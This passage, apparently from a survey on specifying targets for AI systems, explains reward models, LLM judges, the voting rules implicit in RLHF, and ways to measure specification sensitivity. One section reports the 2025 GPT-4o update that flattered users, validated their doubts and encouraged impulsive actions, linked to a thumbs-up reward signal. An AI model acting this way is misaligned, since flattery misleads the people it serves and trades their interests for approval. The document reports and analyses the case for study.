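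Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks answers. A best-of-n policy picks the answer with the highest score, so Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. For RLHF, they found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the chatbot being trained, because different chatbots write different answers. A leaderboard that ranks reward models by accuracy alone can't show this dependence.

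*Discretizing Reward Models* points out that wider gaps between scores help only when the answers differ in quality. Even accurate reward models often give different scores to equally good answers, and training then pushes the policy towards one of them for no reason. GRPO could make this worse, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If ten equally good answers score within 0.01 of one another, the division makes those meaningless differences as large as ones that reflect quality.

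### An added signal and a flattering chatbot

Commercial developers rarely train on a single score, so the weight they give each signal is part of the specification. OpenAI, for example, considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour and popular with users, according to a company statement quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

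OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to paying too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A thumbs-up records how a user feels at that moment, so it has the same weakness as the one-step horizon that led a recommender to choose clickbait. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

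OpenAI said the thumbs data was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" in the flattery when combined. Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed without the weights, or versions of the model trained with one change removed at a time.

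Changes that pass separate tests could still fail when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. Each new signal gets 15 percent of the total weight, taken from the main signal. Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead.

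| Signals in use | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| Main signal only | +0.20 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.6 = +0.08 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.70 × 0.2 − 0.30 × 0.6 = −0.04 |

If a team tested either new signal by itself, the candid answer would win. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not said that its other changes worked as reward signals.

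### Written principles and model judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use language models as judges. In *constitutional AI*, a method developed by Anthropic, a model compares answers according to a list of written principles, and the reward model learns from those choices. For narrower tasks, a judge may follow a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. Developers can then change the target by editing a sentence in either list.

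Some large changes have made surprisingly little difference. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced a list of specific principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models they trained this way still became harmless assistants and expressed no interest in gaining power, though specific principles gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

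In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained one model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans and another on principles that Anthropic wrote. The two performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other refused to answer.

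Average scores can hide such differences, because most requests don't bring the principles into conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles. They gave these to 12 models from four companies and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' behaviour diverged significantly. Strong divergence often pointed to a flaw in the written rules, such as contradictory principles or a principle with several reasonable readings.

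This is consistent with the earlier results. Any sensible set of principles will lead to much the same answer to a request for a recipe, so the choice of principles matters mainly in hard cases, which the stress test focused on. The test also doesn't show what rewording one principle would do, since the 12 models differ in much more than their written rules.

A judge's preferences can also depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with quality, such as the order of the answers. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order. The result was ties on 47 percent of pairs, compared with 31 percent for people. Newer judges may be more consistent, but a developer who had asked GPT-3.5-Turbo only once about each pair would have recorded many of those ties as preferences.

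Two judges can also apply the same rubric with similar overall accuracy but reward different behaviour. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested this on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about whether a source is relevant to a claim and supports it. It measured the judges' accuracy by *F1*, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the claims a judge correctly passes, FP those it wrongly passes and FN those it wrongly rejects. Judges with similar F1 differed substantially in how many claims they passed and in which kind of error they made.

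For example, suppose two judges each check 100 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims passed | 80 | 100 |
| Unsupported claims passed | 0 | 25 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of all claims passed | 40% | 62.5% |

The lenient and strict judges have the same F1 score but would reward different behavior. A policy trained with the lenient judge would earn points for a quarter of its unsupported claims, so training would do less to discourage them. A policy trained with the strict judge would lose points for a fifth of its supported claims and might learn to leave out anything hard to verify.

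*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found that the judges' ranking changed on claims they disagreed about, and that no single model reliably matched the label people had settled on. These are the claims on which the choice of judge affects the reward. Checking each judge's two error rates against human decisions before training would reveal much of the problem. The results suggest that a well-calibrated judge need not be the most expensive model.

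## Combining the preferences of many people

Even careful judges will disagree, because people want different things from a chatbot. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so fitting one to everyone's comparisons combines their conflicting preferences. Standard RLHF combines them using the Borda count, a voting rule that can choose an answer that a majority would vote against.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

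The Bradley–Terry model treats the pooled comparisons as if they came from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. It turns a score gap t into the probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z, the developer chooses scores r to bring σ(r(y) − r(z)) as close as possible to P(y ≻ z) for every pair. When people have different tastes, usually no scores reproduce every share, so the best fit is a compromise.

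To see which compromise, suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same pool, collects unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Fitting minimises the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the choice that people made. For each answer y, the slope of this loss in r(y) is proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

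where z is a random answer from the pool. At the best fit the slope is zero, so y's actual win rate against a random opponent equals the win rate that the model predicts:

average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left-hand side is the answer's win rate, which is its *Borda count* expressed as a share of comparisons won. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate also has a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks answers exactly by Borda count.

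*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later restated the result for RLHF.

Real reward models score every possible answer with one network, so training cannot set each score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that, because of this constraint, a reward model whose scores depend linearly on fixed features of the answers can rank one answer below another even though everyone prefers the first.

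For example, suppose the only feature is length. Everyone prefers a 100-word answer to a padded version of 110 words, but 80 percent of people prefer a detailed 500-word answer to both. The comparisons with the 500-word answer affect the fit most, so scores rise with length and the padded answer scores higher than the 100-word answer, even though everyone prefers the 100-word answer of the two. Real reward models use far more features, and training usually adjusts the features too.

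### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of Borda count going against a majority. Five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Red against green | 5–0 |
| Blue against red | 3–2 |
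| Blue against green | 3–2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, so blue is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that a majority prefers to each other option. But Borda count adds up each colour's pairwise votes, and it puts red first with 7 (5 + 2), ahead of blue with 6 (3 + 3) and green with 2.

If each colour comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These scores imply that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. Everyone prefers red to green, and the model can only approach that 100 percent by widening the gap between their scores, which also lifts red above blue.

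The weaker the KL penalty, the more the error affects the policy. If every answer starts out equally likely, a penalty of strength β = 1 produces a policy that answers red 51 percent of the time and blue 38 percent. With β = 0.1, it answers red about 95 percent of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. The chatbot trained with RLHF almost always answered red. Green was nobody's first choice, but when they removed it from the options, RLHF produced a chatbot that almost always answered blue.

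### How often each answer comes up

The Borda count measures an answer against a random opponent, so it depends on which opponents are common. In the colour example, let g be green's share of the samples. If the developer draws the two colours in a pair independently and a colour drawn against itself counts as half a win, then

Borda count of red − Borda count of blue = 0.5g − 0.1

Red wins if green makes up more than a fifth of the samples, and blue wins if green makes up less. The table assumes that red and blue share the remaining samples equally.

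| Green's share of samples | Red's win rate | Blue's win rate | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.5% | 55.5% | Blue |
| 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | Tie |
| 33% | 63.3% | 56.7% | Red |
| 60% | 78.0% | 58.0% | Red |

Nobody's preferences change between the rows. Red gains from green's presence because it beats green unanimously, while blue beats green only 3–2.

Few developers would think of this share as part of their target, since it usually depends on what the chatbot writes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that language models' default answers to a prompt are too similar for developers to learn people's varied preferences from them, and that a more varied set of candidates improves the learning. A developer who sensibly varies the candidates also changes which answers each one is compared with.

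The ranking also depends on which options are paired. If nearly every pair includes green, the model ranks red and blue mainly by how each does against green, and red comes out well ahead.

A routine cleaning step can reverse the result again. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict and treat the minority votes as noise. Training then works like the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the colour example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue wins however often green comes up. The drawback is that a 51 percent majority counts the same as a unanimous vote.

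An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, get a similar effect by changing the loss function instead of the data. One of their losses approximates the Copeland rule, and another approximates the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. They tested these losses only on synthetic preferences.

If people have the same underlying scores and differ only by random errors, the Bradley–Terry model can exactly reproduce the share of people who prefer one option to the other in every pair, so Borda count and majority votes give the same order however the comparisons are sampled.

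### Near-duplicate answers

Chatbots often word the same answer in several ways, and each paraphrase enters the comparisons as a separate option. Suppose the pool starts with one answer for each colour, so red wins, and someone adds three paraphrases of the red answer. Green's share of the pool falls from a third to a sixth, and blue now wins. The paraphrases hurt red because it always beats green but only ties with them.

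In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of one candidate cannot change the outcome. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt this idea to reward models, where exact copies are rare but close paraphrases are common. They call a method robust if adding an answer similar enough to an existing one barely changes any scores, and they prove that standard reward modelling lacks this property.

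Procaccia and colleagues also ran a test with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, those about art scored highest on average.

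Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. If the space is a square with candidates at three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate next to the third corner mostly splits that corner's weight, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris test, the weighted scores stayed about the same after the duplicates were added.

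To set the weights, the developer must also choose a measure of how similar two answers are and a definition of the space of possible answers. The resulting ranking can be stable and still be wrong. If the weights treated red, blue and green as equally large regions, red would win for any number of paraphrases, even though a majority would prefer blue. Procaccia and colleagues say that their test illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

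### Cycles and lotteries

Sometimes no colour has a majority over all the others. Suppose Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green, while Bob ranks them green, red, blue and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue 2–1, blue beats green 2–1, and green beats red 2–1. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent.

No reward model can represent a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why with a case like this one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Going round the cycle, the three gaps would have to add up to 3 log 2, but

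[r(red) − r(blue)] + [r(blue) − r(green)] + [r(green) − r(red)] = 0

for any scores.

If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 percent. With more answers, a cycle among some three of them becomes more likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives bounds on the probability of cycles from random rankings like these, but says that treating all answers alike is sometimes too restrictive. It also reports that researchers have found cycles in real-world data. A cycle among poor answers does no harm if some better answer beats all of them.

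Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for the answers that no other set beats on average. It is the best strategy in a game where two players each pick an answer and the winner's payoff is the majority margin, P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). The lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it picks blue in the five-person example. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour a probability of one third.

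*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to chatbots. It skips the reward model and trains a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with a method of this type, the chatbot answered blue in the five-person case, whether or not green was an option. In the cyclic case it named each colour about a third of the time, whereas with RLHF it settled on one arbitrary colour.

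Nash learning can also be sensitive to small changes. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two nearly tied answers. If 51 percent of people prefer the first, both RLHF and Nash learning choose it every time. If that share falls to 49 percent, both choose the second every time. This assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. If 51 percent prefer the first answer and both answers start out equally likely, RLHF with a KL penalty of β = 1 would choose the first only 51 percent of the time, but with β = 0.01 it would do so 98 percent of the time.

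Maximal lotteries can also lower an answer's probability when some people rank it higher, which Kim and colleagues list as a weakness. Halpern and colleagues add that near-duplicates of an answer can disturb the lottery however similar they are, although exact copies do not.

### How much value a rule can lose

Going against a majority is not always a mistake, because the minority may care much more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore judge each method by the average value, or utility, that people get from the chatbot's answers. They define a method's *distortion* as

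highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach / average utility of the method's policy

for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 4 means that people could get only a quarter of the possible value.

In the paper's model, each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The number η (written β in the paper, but unrelated to the KL penalty) measures how decisive people are. With η = 5, a person chooses the higher-utility answer in 99.3 percent of comparisons when the utilities differ by 1, and in 62 percent when they differ by 0.1.

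Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at 0.1. With η = 5, the first group nearly always chooses A and the second group chooses B 62 percent of the time. The comparisons come out at almost exactly 50–50:

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50

Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. If there are many answers like B, a method that uses only one comparison per person cannot identify A. Gölz and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no such method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

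| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | (1/2 + o(1))η | (1/2 + o(1))η |
| RLHF | At least (1 − o(1))η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without any limit |

Here o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as η grows. Nash learning matches the best possible guarantee, while RLHF's guarantee is at least about twice as bad. At η = 5 and without a KL limit, the exact bounds guarantee at least 39 percent of the best average utility for Nash learning, but only 16 percent for RLHF.

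The exponential loss under a KL limit comes from a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers the policy can give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer C. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but gets the order of two rarer answers, A and B, wrong. This error matters only if the policy can't switch to C. If the starting policy almost never writes C, the KL limit forces a choice between A and B, and the policy picks the worse one.

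RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, whatever the value of η, only if the two answers in a pair depend on each other, as when certain answers are mostly compared with certain others. Nash learning keeps its guarantee even then. The proof of exponential loss also requires comparisons of answers that the starting policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues do not know how large RLHF's distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting policy, so a developer who samples that way may face a smaller risk.

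The same mathematics applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to their votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues worry that this could affect the ranking, though they do not estimate by how much.

All these figures are for the worst possible population, so they do not predict the loss for an ordinary chatbot. A rule with a better guarantee can also do worse in a particular case than a rule with a weaker one, depending on how strong people's preferences are.

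If comparisons between two answers split evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or people may be divided into two opposed camps. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these situations, but Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two per person are enough to work out which types of people there are and how common each type is.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group rather than the average. This is a *maximin* rule, and in 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues used it to build a version of RLHF called MaxMin-RLHF.

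Suppose each person in the colour example values a first choice at 1, a second choice at 0.5 and a third choice at 0. If the chatbot always answers red, the two red supporters get 1 each and the three blue supporters get 0.5 each. The maximin policy answers red two thirds of the time and blue one third, which gives each person an average of 2/3. This policy would be the same if the blue group had 300 members instead of three.

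The result depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer groups people by age, and both opinions are equally common at every age, each group gets 0.7 from red and 0.6 from blue, so the maximin policy always answers red. Kim and colleagues point out that methods like this generally require information about each person's group, which developers often don't have.

A developer could instead give each view a share of the answers in proportion to its support, for example by picking a person at random and using their first choice. But the developer cannot always infer people's first choices from pairwise data alone. If one person ranks red, green, blue and another ranks the colours in reverse, every pairwise comparison is tied 1–1. The comparisons are also tied if the two rankings are green, red, blue and its reverse, but then nobody's first choice is red. Kim and colleagues therefore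 work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy roughly proportional to them.

The table shows what each rule does with the five people's preferences if there is no KL penalty.

| Rule | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| RLHF, all colours sampled equally | Always red |
| RLHF, green 10 percent of samples | Always blue |
| RLHF after a majority vote on each pair | Always blue |
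| Maximal lottery | Always blue |
| Maximin between the two groups | Red 2/3, blue 1/3 |
| First choice of a random person | Red 2/5, blue 3/5 |

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models instead of choosing one winner. For each pair of answers, the share of models that prefer the first should match the share of people who do. In the colour example, two models with weights of 40 and 60 percent would be enough. A chatbot could then show several answers or let users choose a version, though someone still has to decide between these options.

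### In defence of the standard method

Red may be the right answer for the five people, since all of them rank it first or second, while two rank blue last. If everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, and the three blue supporters value red at v, the average utility is (2 + 3v)/5 for red and 3/5 for blue. Red is better whenever v is more than a third. We can't work out v from the rankings, so we can't tell from them whether Borda count or majority rule serves these people better.

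Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability. It tends to select a compromise that no group strongly dislikes, which may suit a chatbot that talks to everybody. The classic objection is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

A second defence is that many of the counterexamples assume that several people vote on the same pair, but developers often don't collect data that way. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a single person labels each pair, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and chooses a Condorcet winner.

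This weakens the case against RLHF, but a single label is weak evidence of what the wider population thinks. In the colour example, two in five people prefer red to blue, so a label from one randomly chosen person will often contradict the majority. A reward model also gives similar scores to similar answers, which in effect pools labels from different pairs. In the Paris test, each description appeared in only one comparison, but near-duplicates still changed which topic scored highest.

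### Evidence from real people

The failures described so far come from proofs, constructed examples and experiments with simulated opinions. In the experiments, language models trained on these opinions behaved as the theory predicts. But counts of how often the rules pick different answers on real preference data are hard to find, so it is unclear how much the choice of rule matters for a working chatbot.

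In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about matters on which Malaysians might disagree. Each prompt had three answers. Three of the participants judged each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79 percent of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by a majority of the three. On those prompts, a developer who kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded another that a majority also accepted.

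| Position of the answer | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where a majority accepted it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

Answer A looks far ahead if each prompt has one winner, but B is slightly ahead on the other two counts. Part of A's lead may come from arbitrary tie-breaking, which Chua and colleagues allow for, since answers often tie with only three judges. Their study compares ways of counting acceptances, so it does not show how often Borda count and majority rule would disagree.

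Dong and colleagues measured the part of a reward model's error that arises because no single set of scores can reproduce people's combined preferences. In three real datasets, including MT-Bench, which contains judgments of chatbot answers, this part grew as the model distinguished more finely between answers. This suggests that real preferences conflict in the way the theory describes, but a larger error does not necessarily change which answer ranks first.

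Comparing voting rules requires at least three answers per prompt, because with only two, Borda count, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery all follow the majority. It also requires many people to judge the same answers. PRISM gathered opinions from 1,500 people in 75 countries, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes its dataset, Community Alignment, as the first designed to have different people judge the same prompts. It includes 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least 10 people.

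Even with ten judges, the results are quite noisy. If 60 percent of the population prefers one answer to another, ten randomly chosen people will favour the less popular answer 17 percent of the time and split evenly another 20 percent. Anyone comparing voting rules on such data would need to separate real conflicts between the rules from chance differences in who was asked.

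## How to measure specification sensitivity

A team can check how much its choice of target matters before it deploys a system. Researchers have developed four main ways to measure this.

| Method | What the team supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Selection measures | Predictions of several targets for the same people, and the number of places | The share of people whose selection depends on how the targets are weighted |
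| Multiverse analysis | A list of choices with the options for each | The result of every combination |
| Reward distances | Two reward functions | A number between 0 (same order of policies) and 1 (opposite order) |
| Data-dropping checks | The judgments behind a ranking | A few judgments whose removal changes the ranking |

### Best and worst ranks

A hospital with three defensible targets can combine them instead of picking one. It puts the three predictions on a common scale, for example by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and ranks patients by a weighted average. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define *multi-target ambiguity* as the share of people who get a place under some sets of weights but not others. A *stable case* is a person who receives the same decision under every set of weights.

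Here are four imaginary patients competing for one place.

| Patient | Score on target 1 | Score on target 2 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wins on the first target and B on the second, but C wins whenever the first target has between a third and two thirds of the weight. A hospital that tested the two targets separately would wrongly conclude that C never gets the place. D never gets it under any weights, because C scores higher on both targets. The outcome depends on the weights for the other three, so multi-target ambiguity is 75 percent.

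With thousands of patients, nobody can try every set of weights, so Watson-Daniels and colleagues use an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For a given patient, the unknowns are the weights and one switch for each other patient, which is 1 if that other patient ranks higher and 0 if not. The switches add up to the number of patients ahead. A solver finds the weights that minimise this sum, which gives the patient's best rank, and then the weights that maximise it, which gives the worst. If there are 300 places and a patient's rank can vary from 250 to 410, whether that patient gets a place depends on the weights.

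Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied this to the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in partly synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. Nearly 5 percent of patients were ambiguous across the three targets. When they kept one target and switched among near-best models, the figure was just above 1 percent with chronic illnesses as the target and slightly above 2 percent with total costs.

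The paper defines the 5 percent as a share of all patients, but the 1 to 2 percent as a share of the patients whom the best model selects. In a hospital with 10,000 patients and 300 places, 5 percent of all patients is 500 people, more than the number of places, while 2 percent of those selected is six people. The smaller figure also leaves out patients whom another near-best model would add. The choice of target very probably does matter more here than the choice among near-best models, but we can't tell from these two figures by how much.

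The selection was more stable when the hospital had more places to give. When it selected the top 10 percent, more than half of those selected kept their place under any weights. With 1,000 places, more than 500 would go to the same people however the hospital weighted the targets. The rest would depend on the choice of weights, which the hospital might find hard to justify to a patient who missed out.

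The same kind of program can find the weights that select the most or the fewest people from a given group. The share of Black patients was highest with 95 percent of the weight on chronic illnesses, 5 percent on total costs and none on avoidable costs. Across the models, the share of Black patients among those selected varied by more than 10 percentage points. The selected patients' share of costs or illnesses varied by less than 5 points in most comparisons, much as in the original study.

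Multi-target ambiguity has several limitations. It makes no distinction between a patient who loses a place only when one target has 99 percent of the weight and a patient who loses it under half of all weightings. The results also depend on how the team puts the predictions on a common scale. And the measure covers only the targets on the list. If all three understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, the hospital may consistently overlook these people while the measure counts them as stable.

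### What would have changed anyway

Some patients would gain or lose a place even if the hospital kept its target and trained the model again. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure this with a *decision flip rate*. They train the same model many times and, for each patient, calculate the share of pairs of runs that put the patient on opposite sides of a threshold. If 90 of 100 runs flag a patient, 90 × 10 = 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is about 18 percent.

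Miller and Blume compared neural networks with logistic regression on simulated data and on records of heart-attack patients. The two methods often had similar overall performance, but the neural networks' predictions for individual patients varied much more. Changing only the random seed could move those predictions about as much as drawing a new training sample.

Retraining on the old label gives a team a baseline. If a new label replaces 40 of the 300 patients selected, the label looks important, unless retraining alone replaces 35.

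Agreement among models can be misleading too. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts equally good selections instead of equally good models. Suppose ten people compete for five places and six of them are qualified, though nobody knows which six. A model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and 4 ways to choose one of the unqualified people, so 60 selections, including the model's, are equally good by the number of qualified people selected. *Allocation multiplicity* is the existence of many selections with the same, or nearly the same, number of qualified people.

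Jain and colleagues used the released hospital data to measure how many qualified patients every near-best model left out. They ran simulations with 1,000 patients at a time. One setting had 250 places and 320 qualified patients, meaning those who would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. About 87 percent of the patients the models selected were qualified, so each model left out roughly 100 qualified patients. The researchers produced many near-best models by changing the inputs, the training sample, the order of the data or the model's internal weights. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 percent of qualified patients got no place under any of the models. At the upper end, every model left out nearly the same qualified patients.

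Two selections by near-best models gave the same decision for 95 to 99 percent of patients, while two drawn at random from all the equally good selections would have agreed on only 80 percent. A hospital would need to know in advance who was going to be ill to make such a draw, so 80 percent is not a standard for real systems. But the comparison shows that models trained on the same records can agree about whom to leave out and still be wrong.

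### Running every combination

A specification includes choices besides the target, and the effect of one choice can depend on another. In the tax audits, for example, predicting the size of an error instead of its probability seemed to matter much less once the IRS had decided to look for overclaimed credits. Changing one choice at a time can miss such interactions.

A *multiverse analysis* repeats a study's analysis for every combination of reasonable decisions, such as which cases to exclude or how to group ages, and reports the full range of results. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers make dozens of these small decisions, and different decisions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. A *specification curve* is a related method that plots the estimated effect under each combination on one graph, so that readers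 can see whether it keeps the same sign and roughly the same size.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted the method to machine learning. Their example model predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, such as whether to include race as an input, how to group incomes and where to set the cut-off. Each decision had two to five options, which made 61,440 combinations. An analysis of variance can then estimate how much each decision, alone or together with others, contributes to the differences in the results.

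Simson and colleagues also varied how they tested a finished model. They used two ways of grouping people by race, either included or left out small groups, and tested on seven different sets of people, such as everyone or only the residents of one city. This gives 28 ways to test the same model. They measured unfairness with the *equalised odds difference*, which compares how often the model correctly flagged people who had public insurance in each racial group, and how often it wrongly flagged people who did not. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair.

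They found that a single model's score could vary greatly depending on how they tested it. To see how this can happen, suppose a model correctly flags 80 percent of insured white people, 70 percent of insured Black people and 40 percent of insured people in a third group, and makes false alarms equally often in all three. The third group makes up a tenth of the insured people who are not white.

| How the tester treats the groups | Equalised odds difference |
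|---|---|
| Compares all three separately | 0.40 |
| Compares white people with everyone else | 0.13 |
| Leaves out the smallest group | 0.10 |

Each of these choices has a good justification, such as protecting the privacy of people in small groups. A company that tried all three and published only the last could make its model look four times fairer without changing it. Simson and colleagues call this *fairness hacking* and recommend publishing the results of all the reasonable tests to guard against it.

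A team can use the same method for target quantities by adding the label, the follow-up window and the weights to the list of decisions. It then needs a result that means the same thing for every combination of decisions. Accuracy isn't comparable across models if each is tested against its own label, as the sepsis studies showed. It is better to compare the models by the people they select, or by a separate outcome that none of them predicts.

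Ten decisions with two options each make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. A team that cannot run them all can run a random sample. It should not use the combinations tried by an automatic search for the best model, because such searches concentrate on promising combinations and misrepresent the rest.

The share of combinations with a given result is also not a probability. If 80 percent of the combinations favour one group of patients, that may be because the team listed four similar versions of one label and only one of another. Near-duplicate options can skew a multiverse analysis, much as near-duplicate answers skew a Borda count.

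### Distances between reward functions

To compare two reward functions, a developer could train a policy on each and see how the policies behave. This takes a lot of compute, and the outcome depends partly on how well the training went. The developer could instead compute a distance between the reward functions, which requires no training.

A useful distance between two reward functions must ignore the three changes that Skalse and Abate identified as preserving the order of policies: positive rescaling, potential-based shaping, and moving reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's fails this test, since doubling every reward creates a large numerical difference but leaves the order the same. Subtraction can also understate a change that matters. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs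 creates only a tiny difference, even though it reverses the order of the policies.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first widely used distance of this kind, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ through action a with

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

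where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The first two terms in the bracket cancel any bonus that depends only on which state the agent leaves or enters, and the last is the same for every move. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions across randomly drawn moves. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes it out, the distance is √(1 − ρ)/√2. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22, and a correlation of −1 gives 1.

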